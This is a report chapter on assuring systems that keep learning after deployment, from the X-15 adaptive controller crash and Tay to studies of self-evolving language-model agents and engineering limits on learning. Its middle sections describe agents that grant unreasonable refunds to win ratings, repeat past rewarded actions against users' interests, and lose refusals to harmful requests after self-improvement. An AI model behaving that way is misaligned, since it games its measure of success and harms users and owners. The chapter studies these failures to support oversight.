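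These results assume that the patients stay much the same. Feng and colleagues also tested a case in which conditions kept changing, so an update could look better at one moment but be worse on average. BAC then ended with a sensitivity of 63 per cent, against 77 per cent for software that never changed, although the difference over the whole run was only about 2.5 points. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), a follow-up that designs rules for changing conditions, confirms that the earlier guarantees hold only if the data keep coming from the same distribution. This is a serious limitation for field learning because its main attraction is that it can respond to changing conditions.

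The rules also require the right answers, which a hospital may eventually get for its patients but a minehunting vehicle often cannot. Even in the simpler medical setting, Feng and colleagues found that neither BAC nor BABR could limit errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest that experts might review the software thoroughly every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic rule. The FDA's *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software* describes a project on such rules that the agency began with Feng in December 2020.

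### Validating the learning process

Another approach would be to validate the way a system learns, and then trust what it learns without testing each new version. Air forces treat pilots somewhat like this, since they do not re-examine a pilot each time the pilot learns something from a flight. The Defense Science Board thought that the way people qualify other people could be a starting point for research on machines.

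The comparison with pilots is useful but limited. Examiners have long experience of how people learn, and a pilot who has one bad landing is unlikely to forget how to read an altimeter. Nobody has comparable experience with a new learning algorithm. A pilot's bad habit also stays mostly with that pilot, but a fleet that shares its updates can acquire the same fault overnight. Air forces re-examine their pilots at intervals, so the comparison supports testing less often, but not stopping.

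The Department of Defense's manual allows for testing the learning algorithm as a separate component. It notes that the same training data can produce different models on different runs, so testers would have to repeat the training many times. For field learning, they would also have to vary the system's experiences. Each trial would then cover an entire learning history, in which testers start from the approved version, give it months of simulated landings, and test the result.

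Testers could generate 2,995 independent histories and make one test landing after each. If all the landings succeeded, they could claim with 95 per cent confidence that the average failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. But an average of 1 in 1,000 could mean that every aircraft fails once in a thousand landings, or that one aircraft in a thousand has learned something disastrous and fails every time. To show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 histories produce an unsafe aircraft, testers would have to test each of the 2,995 resulting aircraft thoroughly, which at 2,995 landings each would take about nine million landings.

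The simulated histories would also have to resemble real ones, including any that an opponent arranges. Since the order of experiences can matter, even ten different lessons could arrive in more than 3.6 million sequences. The validation would apply only while the learning rule stayed the same, so a system that can rewrite its own rule would need validating again each time it did so.

Engineers can sometimes replace all these trials with a proof that every version the system could learn has the property they need. The landing aircraft stops in v²/(2a) metres, where v is its touchdown speed and a its deceleration. To stop within 800 metres, it needs a deceleration of at least v²/1,600. If separate software enforces that limit, the aircraft can learn any combination of speed and braking that respects it, and the proof remains valid without a new test. At 60 metres per second the minimum deceleration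 is 2.25 metres per second squared, which rules out the learned setting of 2. At 54 metres per second the minimum is about 1.82, so that setting is allowed.

This proof covers only stopping distance. It assumes the tyres grip well enough to deliver the required deceleration, which they may not on ice. The aircraft could satisfy the limit by approaching so slowly that it stalls, so the engineers would also have to set a minimum speed. Nobody can write a comparable formula for what counts as a mine, so testers of a neural network that recognises mines must again rely on counting trials.

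## How learning in the field goes wrong

Tests and proofs cover only the dangers that engineers thought to include, and systems that change in use have repeatedly failed in other ways. One of these failures, involving a controller with only a few adjustable numbers, killed one person.

### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew to the edge of space between 1959 and 1968. One of the three aircraft carried the MH-96, a controller that adjusted its own gain, or how strongly it responded to an error. If the pilot commanded one rate of pitch and the instruments measured another, the MH-96 moved the tail surfaces in proportion to the difference. With a gain of 0.5, an error of 10 degrees per second would move them by 5 degrees.

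The right gain depends on the air. In thin air the tail has little effect, so the controller has to move it a long way. In dense air the same gain makes the aircraft overshoot each correction and begin to oscillate. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, explain how the MH-96 dealt with this. It filtered its own output to keep only the frequencies at which instability was likely to appear, and compared the strength of that signal with a fixed threshold:

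y = |filtered output| − threshold

When y rose above zero, the MH-96 lowered the gain. Otherwise it raised the gain, because the designers wanted the strongest response the aircraft could stand.

NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reports that the MH-96 improved handling most during re-entry, when flight conditions change fastest, but that its rule for setting the gain could fail. Large or rapid pilot commands could saturate the electronics and keep the component that set the gain from detecting the oscillation, so it raised the gain when it should have lowered it. The tail surfaces could move at only about 26 degrees per second, so they fell behind the controller's commands, and the late corrections kept the oscillation going. The same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so a pitch oscillation could leave no movement for roll control. This had made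 the aircraft briefly uncontrollable on two other flights.

In *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the last flight, on 15 November 1967. A minute after launch, a motor in a wingtip experiment began arcing and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system. The aircraft slowly drifted off its heading and went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound. It came out of the spin upside down, in a 45-degree dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began to swing the tail surfaces back and forth to their limits. After another 17 seconds the aircraft started to break up, and the pilot, Michael Adams, died within moments.

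Investigators have disagreed about what started the accident. According to the short biography *Michael J. Adams*, the accident board concluded that Adams let the aircraft drift because of distraction, a misread display and possibly vertigo. NASA (2015), summarising a later re-analysis, says the accident began with the electrical fault, and adds that ground staff failed to tell Adams about the problems they could see. There is less doubt about how it ended. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the oscillation destroyed the aircraft, and that Adams could probably have prevented it by switching off the MH-96 when he changed to manual control. So the controller's adaptation does not seem to have caused the spin, but it removed the chance to recover from the dive.

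The MH-96 had flown 64 times without a crash. By the earlier arithmetic for trials without a failure, that record rules out only crash rates above about 4.6 per cent.

Four decades later, Dydek and colleagues simulated the accident, modelling both the aircraft and its controller. They represented the electrical fault as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface, and the simulated aircraft drifted, spun and oscillated much as the real one had. They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, which calculates how much of the error comes from the control surfaces reaching their limits and adapts only to the rest. With the same fault, the simulated aircraft recovered and completed its flight.

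Dydek and colleagues conclude that every X-15 flight would have been safe with a modern controller. Their simulation doesn't fully support this, because it didn't include a pilot who could misread a display. But the comparison suggests that the problem was this particular adjustment rule, and that a better rule can avoid adjusting to misleading evidence.

### Being taught by an opponent

Nobody was trying to mislead the MH-96, but anyone fielding a military system has to expect deliberate deception. Tate and colleagues warn that an opponent could present situations that teach a system a bad habit when little is at stake, then exploit that habit when the stakes are high.

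Suppose a system guarding a base learns how likely an aircraft on a given route is to be hostile. After n flights, all harmless, a standard formula called Laplace's rule of succession gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that the next one is hostile. If the system alerts its operator only when the chance is at least 1 per cent, an opponent can send 99 harmless drones along the route. The estimate is then 1/101, so the hundredth drone can carry a bomb without raising an alert.

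Each of the 99 updates is a reasonable response to the evidence, so someone who checked them one at a time might approve them all. The formula assumes that future flights will resemble past ones, and here the opponent decides whether they do.

An opponent can also look for weaknesses in a frozen system, but cannot create new ones by giving it experience. Misleading a system that learns is harder than it sounds, because the opponent has to know roughly how it learns and, ideally, see whether the deception has worked. Systems that learn quickly are probably the easiest to mislead. The jammer that Haigh proposes has to learn from a single observation, so a single deception may be enough.

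The best-known public case is Tay, a chatbot meant to learn from its conversations, which Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Some users deliberately fed it racist and abusive language, and it soon began posting similar messages. Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Some of the offensive posts involved no learning, because users could tell Tay to repeat their words. Tay illustrates only part of the warning from Tate and colleagues, because its users taught it bad behavior but did not wait for a moment when more was at stake.

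### Forgetting

A neural network stores many skills in the same weights, so an update that improves one skill can damage another. Suppose a model has two weights and its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In an old task, the input is (1, 0) and the correct answer is 1, which the weights (1, 0) produce. In a new task, the input is (1, 1) and the correct answer is 3, but the model outputs 1. Ordinary training on the new task raises both weights equally, to (2, 1). The model now gets the new task right, but its answer to the old one has changed from 1 to 2.

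The weights (1, 2) would have solved both tasks, but nothing in the new data favoured them. Engineers can reduce the problem by mixing old examples into the new training data, if the system has room to store them or can get them from elsewhere.

In *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (2023), Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues call forgetting a key risk for US Navy software that keeps learning in use. Their design for a system to track movements on aircraft carrier decks includes a set of test images for detecting lost skills. They tried it on pictures of rotated digits. A model that had seen digits turned by up to 10 degrees recognised all those turned by 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22 per cent of those turned by 90 to 120. Retraining in use extended the system's range when the images changed slowly, but made little difference when they changed fast. They did not report how much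 the retrained models forgot.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) report a clearer case of forgetting in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, a set of experiments on AI agents that change themselves. One agent, SEAgent, learns to operate a computer by practising the steps at which it recently failed. In tests after this training, it carried out harmful instructions that it had refused before, and it no longer avoided phishing websites. Tests of its computer skills would not have revealed either loss.

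### Feedback loops

A system that learns from its own actions also affects which data it sees next. Suppose a jammer can choose between technique A, which works 60 per cent of the time, and technique B, which works 80 per cent of the time. It tries each once, then always uses the one with the better average record. There is a 12 per cent chance (0.6 × 0.2) that A works on its first trial and B fails. B's average then stays at zero while A's stays above zero, so the jammer uses the worse technique for ever. More experience can't correct the mistake, because the jammer never tries B again.

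Engineers can make the system try B again from time to time, but in combat each trial could cost an aircraft.

Shao and colleagues observed a loop of this kind in a simulated customer-service agent. The agent stored its past conversations with their customer ratings and consulted these records in later conversations. The experiment ran for 100 rounds, with ten test queries after every ten rounds. The agent's behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. Each further refund could earn another high rating and strengthen the habit, while the agent learned less about how customers would rate a polite refusal.

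Ten queries are too few to measure the size of the change precisely. But the timing matters for planning inspections, because an agent that passed at round 50 was unsafe by round 60.

### Satisfying the measure instead of the purpose

The refund agent is also an example of a system learning from an imperfect measure of success. Its owner wanted satisfied customers at a reasonable cost, but the ratings measured only satisfaction. The aircraft with the hot brakes could go wrong in the same way if it learned only from brake temperature, because it would do best by not braking at all.

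Shao and colleagues tested this problem with 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case, they gave an agent a history in which a simple action had usually earned good feedback, then a new request that called for something else. In one medical case, the user had been shot, but the agent only offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated the action that had worked before, against the interests of the user or the owner, in more than 60 per cent of cases. None of the tested models did so without memory.

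The figures show how readily a capable model follows its own record, but not how often an agent would acquire such a habit in ordinary use, because the experimenters wrote these histories themselves. When the experimenters told the models to treat memories as references and decide independently, the average unsafe rate fell from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent.

### Agents that become less safe as they improve

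An agent's past successes can also make it more willing to carry out harmful requests. Shao and colleagues let a programming agent work through a set of ordinary software problems three times and write down strategies that had helped. The agent used Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large Chinese model whose weights stayed fixed. Before this, it refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code in a separate test. With its own strategies added to its instructions, it refused only 54.4 per cent. The share of harmful requests that it completed rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. (In the remaining quarter of cases it neither refused nor succeeded.)

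Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test more widely in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They gave seven models memories drawn only from harmless tasks, then tested each model on three sets of harmful or risky tasks, covering web browsing and household work. The rate of unsafe behaviour rose in all 21 comparisons.

A longer prompt can itself change how a model behaves, so Zhao and colleagues ran a control. They removed the memories and padded the instructions to the same length. On a set of harmful web tasks, the five models in this comparison carried out the following percentages:

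| Model | Before storing memories | With memories | Same length, no memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The extra length explains little of the rise, so the content of the memories is the likely cause. Zhao and colleagues think this is because a record of a completed task shows the agent how to proceed but seldom when to stop. A note on lighting a stove is harmless in most kitchens, but it can encourage the agent to light one when it shouldn't. Retrieving more memories at once made the agents even less safe.

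Part of the rise reflects greater competence. In some cases a model had failed at a harmful task because it wrote its commands in the wrong format, and the memories corrected the format. This was the main reason in 39 per cent of the household tasks where Claude 4.5 Sonnet changed from safe to unsafe. The agent may have been just as likely to attempt these tasks before it had the memories.

Storing refusals as well as successes reduced the harm but also led the agents to refuse some harmless requests. A commander might therefore find such an agent safer but less helpful.

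Agents that rewrite their own procedures can have the same problem. Shao and colleagues used an automatic method to improve how a group of agents wrote code, and scored each version only on programming tasks. The best version made three attempts at each task, then combined them or chose one. This last step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which for harmful requests was often the most dangerous. Refusals fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent, and completed harmful requests rose from 54.4 to 83.1 per cent.

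The evidence on agents that write their own tools is harder to interpret. Shao and colleagues had eight models write a tool for a harmless task and then handle a similar task with a security risk. On average, 65.5 per cent of the second attempts were unsafe. But the study did not compare these agents with ones that wrote a new tool each time, whose tools might also have been insecure. Reusing a tool does, however, allow one mistake to affect many later tasks.

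Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABench*, compared each self-changing agent with a copy that could not change. They built 48 sequences of tasks for a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. The assistant first did ordinary jobs and could revise its instructions, memory or tools in response to feedback. The researchers then stopped it from learning and tested whether those revisions caused harm in other tasks. In one example, an assistant applied a rule that had helped with an earlier task and gave someone access details they did not need.

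The models were GPT 5.6 Luna, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K2.5. The self-changing agents usually completed more of the later tasks than their unchanging copies, but every model had safety failures with every kind of change, while the copies had none. The study's design exaggerates this contrast, because Das and colleagues searched for sequences that produced failures and selected test tasks that the unchanging agent could handle safely. The results therefore show that ordinary feedback can lead to unsafe changes, but not how often this happens in normal use.

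Small declines could also add up. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates that an agent that loses 1 per cent of its safety compliance in each generation will lose about 40 per cent after 50 generations, since 0.99⁵⁰ is about 0.605. This resembles the bio-creep that Feng and colleagues found in medical software, except that the agent may also be getting better at its main job, in which case every version will pass tests that measure only that job.

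The measured declines are less regular than the calculated one. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, models that trained on their own data gradually became less safe, but the refund agent changed abruptly. Most of the agents that Zhao and colleagues tested became less safe early, then levelled off, though safety declined further in runs of more than 800 steps. None returned to its original level of safety by itself. So inspectors can't assume that a decline that starts slowly will stay slow, or that an agent will recover if they leave it alone.

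### Which failures a limit would have prevented

The MH-96 already limited its adaptation with a maximum gain, but the maximum was the same at every altitude, so a value that suited thin air was far too high lower down. Lowering the maximum as the air grew denser would probably have prevented the final oscillation. But that would have required a reliable measurement of the air, and the Air Force had developed self-adjusting controllers partly to avoid needing one.

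Limiting the gain would not have prevented the arcing that began the trouble. According to NASA, the wingtip experiment had flown at lower altitudes without incident, and engineers assumed it would be safe higher up. A fixed-gain aircraft could have carried the same untested motor.

If Microsoft had frozen Tay before release, users could not have taught it anything, though they could still have made it repeat their words. Freezing would also have stopped the forgetting in SEAgent, because its weights would not have changed. It would have prevented all the failures in the 40 cases with misleading histories, because models without a memory made no unsafe choices in those cases.

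GPT-4o carried out 37 per cent of harmful web tasks before it had any memories and 51 per cent afterwards, so freezing it at the start would have prevented only the increase, about a quarter of the final rate. A system can also learn to satisfy the wrong measure during its original training, and freezing it then preserves the fault.

It also matters when an agent is frozen. If the owner of the refund agent had frozen it at round 50, it would have kept its earlier, safer behaviour. By round 60, the agent had the new habit, so freezing it then would have preserved that habit, and the owner would have had to revert to an earlier version.

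Retraining between missions doesn't remove these dangers. It can make a model forget old tasks as easily as learning in the field can, and the training data may still reflect the system's own choices. A minehunting vehicle that searches only where its model predicts mines will bring back few pictures of mines anywhere else. Engineers can test the new model on old tasks before sending it out, but if their test pictures come from the same missions, the test may not reveal that the model misses mines in places the vehicle didn't search.

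## Ways to limit learning, and to vary the limit

An owner can allow a system some learning and forbid the rest, rather than freezing it or letting it change freely. Tate and colleagues allowed for this in their licensing proposal. The approving authority would state in the licence the permitted missions and surroundings, how people are to use the system and, if it learns, how much it may learn and where it may apply the results. The authority could approve several levels of learning, depending on the test results.

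The authority would widen the licence as evidence came in. Tate and colleagues give the example of a reconnaissance drone that plans its own routes but has trouble avoiding trees and buildings in high winds. The authority might first license it for light winds over flat ground, then for stronger winds or obstructed ground but not both, and finally for general use. Learning could also be divided into tiers. Higher tiers would allow more sophisticated behaviour but be harder to license. Developers would have to build these tiers into the system's architecture from the start.

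One proposal would require the system to be relicensed at intervals, or after particular events, because its behaviour would keep changing. The new licence might be wider or narrower than the old one. If it was narrower, the owner might be able to reset the system to the state it was in when it entered use. Monitoring software would compare the system's decisions with a model of good behaviour, and a growing mismatch could trigger a recall. Tate and colleagues concluded that the test methods of 2016 were not good enough to support fielding systems that learn.

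A licence of this kind has to set a limit on learning that engineers can enforce, and they can express that limit in several ways.

### Which parts may learn

Lange and colleagues suggest layered learning, in which designers divide a task into layers and choose a learning method for each. In a naval system, the layers might be recognising targets, planning patrols and steering each vehicle. Researchers first used the idea in simulated robot football. A neural network learned to intercept the ball, and the players used that skill while a decision tree learned when a pass was safe. Finally, a reinforcement learner used the tree's confidence in a pass to each teammate as one of its inputs.

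In a variant called robust layered learning, designers also fix the interfaces between layers. A higher layer sends down a target state, and the layer below works out how to reach it. Designers can replace the method in one layer without changing the others much, so they can choose which layers learn and which follow fixed rules. They could start with fixed rules in every layer and add learning only where the rules perform badly.

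Suppose the landing aircraft has a planning layer that chooses its speed and braking, and a control layer that moves the brakes and flaps. If only the planning layer learns, the control layer will still respond to each command as it did in the tests. But it may receive commands that the testers never sent it, so some of its test evidence may no longer apply. If only the control layer learns, the planning layer's usual braking command may produce different braking.

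*Mimir* (2026) describes a similar division in an AI agent that controls irrigation. Experience from past seasons can change the principles in the agent's memory, which influence its later proposals. That experience can't change the model's weights, the agent's physical model of the world or the constraints that apply while the agent runs. The memory also can't rank or execute actions. A bad lesson can therefore lead to a bad proposal but can't remove the constraints on it. The agent could still waste water in ways the constraints allow.

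### How far the parameters may move

Engineers can also let a part learn but keep it close to its approved version. Let w₀ be the list of approved parameters and w the current list. The limit is

‖w − w₀‖ ≤ r

where the left side is the ordinary straight-line distance: the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an update crosses this boundary, the software moves w straight back towards w₀ until the distance is r.

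In a linear model, this limits the system's behaviour as well as its parameters. Suppose a minehunting vehicle scores each sonar contact by multiplying its features x by the weights w and adding the results, which gives w · x. It treats a contact as a mine if the score is at least 0.6. If the engineers scale the features so that x never has a length above 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|w · x − w₀ · x| ≤ ‖w − w₀‖ × ‖x‖ ≤ r

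With r = 0.2, no score can move by more than 0.2. Whatever the vehicle has learned, a contact that the approved version scored at 0.9 will still score at least 0.7, so the vehicle will treat it as a mine. A score of 0.7 could fall to 0.5, and the vehicle might then ignore the contact.

Only contacts with approved scores between 0.4 and 0.8 can change class, so testers can count them in advance. If 3 per cent of the test contacts fall in that band, learning can change the answer for at most those 3 per cent, and the old results remain valid for the rest. The approving authority can reduce this share by lowering r, but the limit does not ensure that the changes it still allows are correct.

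Limiting each parameter separately is simpler, but the overall distance can then be large. If each of 100 weights may move by 0.2, the distance can reach 2. To keep it within 0.2 when all the weights move equally, each may move by only 0.02.

No such simple guarantee holds for deep networks, because each layer can magnify the changes in the layers before it. In a toy network of ten layers, each of which multiplies its input by a single weight of 1, an input of 1 gives an output of 1. If all ten weights rise to about 1.063, the distance from the approved weights is only 0.2, but the output rises to 1.85. Engineers can calculate worst-case bounds for real networks, but these are often too loose to be useful.

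This is a good reason to freeze the deep part of a network and let only a final linear layer learn, as in Haigh's design for a jammer. If the feature vector has length at most 1, the biases stay fixed and each class's weights stay within 0.2 of their approved values, the gap between two classes' scores can shrink by at most 0.4. A signal therefore can't change class if its class led by more than 0.4 under the approved weights.

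### Which version to measure from

The guarantee depends on measuring the distance from the approved version. If a system may move by r from its *latest* version at each update, it can be as far as kr from the approved one after k updates. With r = 0.2, the score of the contact that started at 0.9 could fall to 0.5 after two updates. Updates in unrelated directions partly cancel, so 100 of them might typically cover a distance of about 10r instead of 100r. But an opponent who repeats the same deception can push them all in the same direction.

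*STABLE* (2026), a method for training networks on one task after another, aims to keep the parameters within a set distance of the solution to the previous task. It strengthens the pull towards that solution when the parameters move too far away and weakens it when they come closer. Because each finished task supplies a new reference solution, the parameters can move further from their original values with every task.

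*Simple Flow Gradient* (2026) compares the two kinds of limit in experiments on fine-tuning control policies. It measures how far each policy's actions moved from those of the starting policy, and the total length of the path it took. A limit on each step cut the path from about 1,400 to 80, but the policy still ended 2.3 from its start, compared with 3.3 without the limit. An anchor that pulled the policy towards its starting point allowed a longer path, of about 430, but kept the distance near 1.1. Limiting each step made the learning less erratic, but the anchor kept the policy closer to its starting point.

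Changes also add up if engineers limit how much each update alters the system's behaviour instead of its parameters. *MMLA* (2026) proves a bound for AI agents whose updates each slightly alter the probabilities of their actions. For example, if each update can change a probability by at most 1 percentage point, 30 updates can change it by up to 30 points. The bound holds only in situations where the limit applies, and an update that changes little in the cases engineers measured may change much more in others.

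A fixed reference can also let a system that has improved get worse again, as in Feng and colleagues' simulations. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, suggests using two references. The owner would compare an updated agent's performance on its main objective with the current version's, so that each update has to be a real improvement, but compare its protected abilities with those of a fixed earlier version. The owner could replace the fixed version after testing the new one against it. Lonkar shows that the losses permitted at each replacement add up, so frequent replacement weakens the protection.

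### How fast the system may learn

A limit on speed gives people time to notice a change before it becomes large. In a common update rule,

w ← w − ηg

g is the correction suggested by the latest error, and η is the learning rate. If the software caps the length of g at 1 and sets η to 0.01, each update moves the parameters by at most 0.01. Twenty updates can then move them by at most 0.2. An allowance of 20 updates since approval therefore gives the same guarantee as r = 0.2, but an allowance of 20 updates per mission does not, unless the system returns to its approved version after each one.

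Slower learning can also force an opponent to spend longer on a deception. If the base-defence system described earlier counted only one flight a day on each route, the opponent would have to spread the 99 harmless drones over 99 days. The system would take just as long to learn that a new civilian route was harmless.

Counting updates is less useful for AI agents that learn from written memories, because a single lesson can have a large effect. Shao and colleagues' refund agent apparently picked up its habit from one case. Other systems must learn quickly. A damaged aircraft, for example, may need new control settings within seconds.

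### What the system may try

Trying a new action can itself cause an accident, so safe exploration methods allow only trials that seem safe based on earlier results.

Suppose the landing aircraft touches down at 60 metres per second on an 800-metre runway. With its approved braking of 3 metres per second squared, it stops with 200 metres to spare. Engineers assume that easing the braking by 1 unit lengthens the stop by at most 400 metres. The aircraft may therefore try 2.5, because easing by half a unit adds at most 200 metres. That landing takes 720 metres and leaves 80, so the aircraft may next try 2.3. The steps get smaller and never cause an overrun, and the braking approaches 2.25, the least that can stop the aircraft on this runway.

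The result depends on the engineers' assumption. If they had assumed 200 metres, the correct rate close to the approved setting, instead of 400, the aircraft could have tried a braking of 2 straight away. It would have needed 900 metres and run off the end.

SafeOpt, an algorithm published in 2015, uses a statistical model called a Gaussian process for the same purpose. The model gives an estimate for each untried setting and a margin of uncertainty, which grows with distance from the settings already tried. The algorithm tries a setting only if even a pessimistic estimate is above the safety threshold. Among these, it favours those that might improve performance or show that more settings are safe. In 2016 Felix Berkenkamp, Angela Schoellig and Andreas Krause used SafeOpt to tune the controller of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. They gave it initial settings that flew the drone safely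 but poorly, and it found better ones in real flight without human help.

SafeOpt guarantees safety only with high probability, and only if its model correctly describes how sharply performance can change between neighbouring settings. The method also suits a controller with a few settings better than a network with millions of weights. It needs a safe setting to start from, which a damaged aircraft may no longer have.

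### When, where and from what data

Engineers can also restrict when and where a system learns or applies what it has learned. The landing aircraft could update its settings after it parks but never between the start of its approach and the end of its landing roll. It could learn only at a training base, or apply what it learns on hot runways only at hot runways. The earlier calculation of test landings showed that this last restriction can greatly reduce the testing needed for re-verification, provided the software keeps the old settings elsewhere.

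A filter on the data can block readings that would teach the system something false. Tate and colleagues mention detectors that screen out highly anomalous inputs before they affect learning. Such a filter would stop a broken temperature sensor from changing how the aircraft lands. But it might also discard the signal of a new radar, which a jammer needs to learn from. It would also let through all 99 of the opponent's drones, because each one looks normal.

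Another option is to require repeated evidence. The irrigation agent in *Mimir* updates its memory only when a problem recurs often enough to meet a set condition. This rule protects the agent from learning from a single freak event, but it delays every useful lesson and doesn't stop an opponent who repeats a trick.

Sharing lessons across a fleet needs its own limit. If one aircraft learns a setting that fails once in 100 landings, and it lands ten times a day, it will have about one failure every ten days. If 20 aircraft with the same schedule adopt the setting, the fleet will have about two failures a day. The owner could collect lessons from every aircraft but try each lesson on a single aircraft first, though the others would have to wait for it.

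### Limits in flight: NASA's F-15

NASA tested several of these limits together on a heavily modified F-15 fighter. Its Intelligent Flight Control System was designed to keep a damaged aircraft flyable. A fixed controller compared the aircraft's movements with those of an ideal model, and three small neural networks, for pitch, roll and yaw, added corrections when the two differed. Each correction was a weighted sum of the network's inputs, and the weights changed in flight. With all the weights at zero, the networks added nothing, so limiting the size of the weights also limited how far the system could depart from the fixed controller.

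Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, describe two limits on the learning itself. Each weight in the networks had a maximum size, and "dead zones" made the networks ignore small errors. Engineers set each dead zone at 120 per cent of the errors they saw when they flew a healthy aircraft through moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator.

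Other limits applied to the aircraft's movements and the networks' commands. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues) describes two sets of flight limits that the pilot could choose between. The tighter set allowed 90 degrees of bank and a roll rate of 75 degrees per second, while the looser one allowed any bank angle and 300 degrees per second. If the aircraft went outside the chosen set, it returned to its conventional controls. The pilot therefore had a simple way to vary the limit on when the networks could operate.

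In simulations, these flight limits reacted too late. When the engineers simulated a fault that made the pitch network command a sudden, sustained climb, the system switched the network off at 6 g (six times the force of gravity), but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g. Larson and colleagues added a "floating limiter", which let the networks' commands change at full speed within a window that itself moved slowly. When a command kept moving in one direction and reached the edge of the window, the limiter slowed it and signalled the networks to stop learning. If this lasted for a quarter of a second, or a tenth of a second in pitch, the aircraft went back to its conventional controls. With the limiter, the same simulated fault produced a peak of about 2.3 g.

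In flight, the team simulated damage by freezing one of the two stabilators, the tail surfaces that provide most of the pitch and roll control. Two pilots then flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling from 1 (best) to 10. With the networks on, pitch control generally improved, but one pilot had roll oscillations in two of the three tests and rated roll control 7. Without the networks, the same pilot had rated these two failures 4 and 3.

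Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the problem to one weight in the pitch network. A weight in the roll network could have compensated, but it barely changed because the roll errors were too small to exceed the dead zone. When they raised the roll weight to its maximum in a computer model, the roll response became normal. The dead zone, which was intended to prevent unnecessary learning, had therefore blocked a correction that was needed. The limits on individual weights didn't prevent the problem, because it came from a combination of values that were each permitted.

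These ratings are a rough guide at best, partly because the pilots were also learning. One pilot rated the same failure 5 on a first attempt and 3 on a later day, both times without the networks.

Another set of flights tested a different kind of damage, a loss of pitch stability. In *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, Bosworth measured the phase margin, the extra lag a control loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. In the most severe case flown with the networks, they raised the margin from 17.4 to 46.3 degrees. But the networks' weights didn't settle. When the pilot repeated a test with increasingly rapid stick movements, one weight kept changing until it reached its limit.

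The networks learned from errors in following the pilot's commands and had no measure of stability. As they kept adapting, the aircraft followed commands more closely but lost some of its margin against rapid oscillations. The MH-96 in the X-15 had a similar weakness, since it kept raising its gain until it detected trouble. In the F-15, the cap on the weight at least kept it from growing further. The safety disengagements happened only after very aggressive pilot inputs, according to Bosworth's summary slides.

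Burken, Hanson and colleagues describe a redesign in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*. The old roll network had a separate dead zone for each input; one blocked almost everything, and another let almost everything through. The new design used a single, smaller dead zone for each axis. It also changed the inputs to the networks, because one input had tended to push its weight in only one direction.

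The redesigned networks learned more slowly during hard manoeuvres. If G is the normal learning rate, B the list of inputs and R a set of tuning values, the new rate was

Ĝ = G / (1 + BᵀRB)

so large inputs reduced it. The weights also decayed, because at each step the software multiplied the old weight by a number slightly below 1. If that number were 0.999, for example, at the system's 80 steps per second, a weight would halve in about nine seconds unless new errors renewed it. Decay of this kind makes a system drift back towards its approved version when it has nothing new to learn.

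With a stabilator jammed, the average rating for precise formation flying was 4 without the networks, 5 with the original ones and 3 with the redesigned ones. In a separate rolling manoeuvre, the largest error in roll rate fell from about 14 degrees per second without the networks to 7 with the redesigned ones. Burken and colleagues caution that they would need more ratings to be sure. They also made all the changes at once, so the ratings don't show which helped most. But the redesign suggests that tighter limits are not always safer, since it let the networks respond to smaller errors and the aircraft handled better.

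### Varying the limit

The right limit depends on the mission, so the approving authority could test several levels in advance and let authorised people choose among them. The levels below for the landing aircraft are invented, but the distances are calculated from the earlier stopping formula. The approved settings are a touchdown speed of 60 metres per second and braking of 3 metres per second squared.

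| Level | What may change | Largest change per landing | Longest possible stop | Shortest runway | Largest cut in brake heating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | None | 600 m | 800 m | None |
| 1 | Braking, down to 2.7 m/s² | 0.05 m/s² | 667 m | 900 m | 10% |
| 2 | Braking, down to 2.4 m/s² | 0.1 m/s² | 750 m | 1,000 m | 20% |
| 3 | Braking, down to 2 m/s², and touchdown speed, down to 57 m/s | 0.2 m/s² and 1 m/s | 900 m | 1,200 m | 37% |

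At every level, the runway is at least a third longer than the longest possible stop, as it is for the approved version. The last column gives the largest reduction in the average rate at which the brakes take in heat, which shows what the owner gives up by choosing a lower level. Level 3 allows the greatest reduction but also lowers the approach speed from 1.3 to about 1.24 times the stalling speed, so the authority might allow it only in calm air.

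Testers have to examine the worst combination of settings at each level. At level 3, the aircraft takes longest to stop if it learns the gentlest braking but keeps its original speed, while the risk of stalling is greatest at the lowest speed. Two settings have only four combinations of extremes to check, but 20 have more than a million, and the worst case may lie between the extremes. This is another reason to let only a few settings change.

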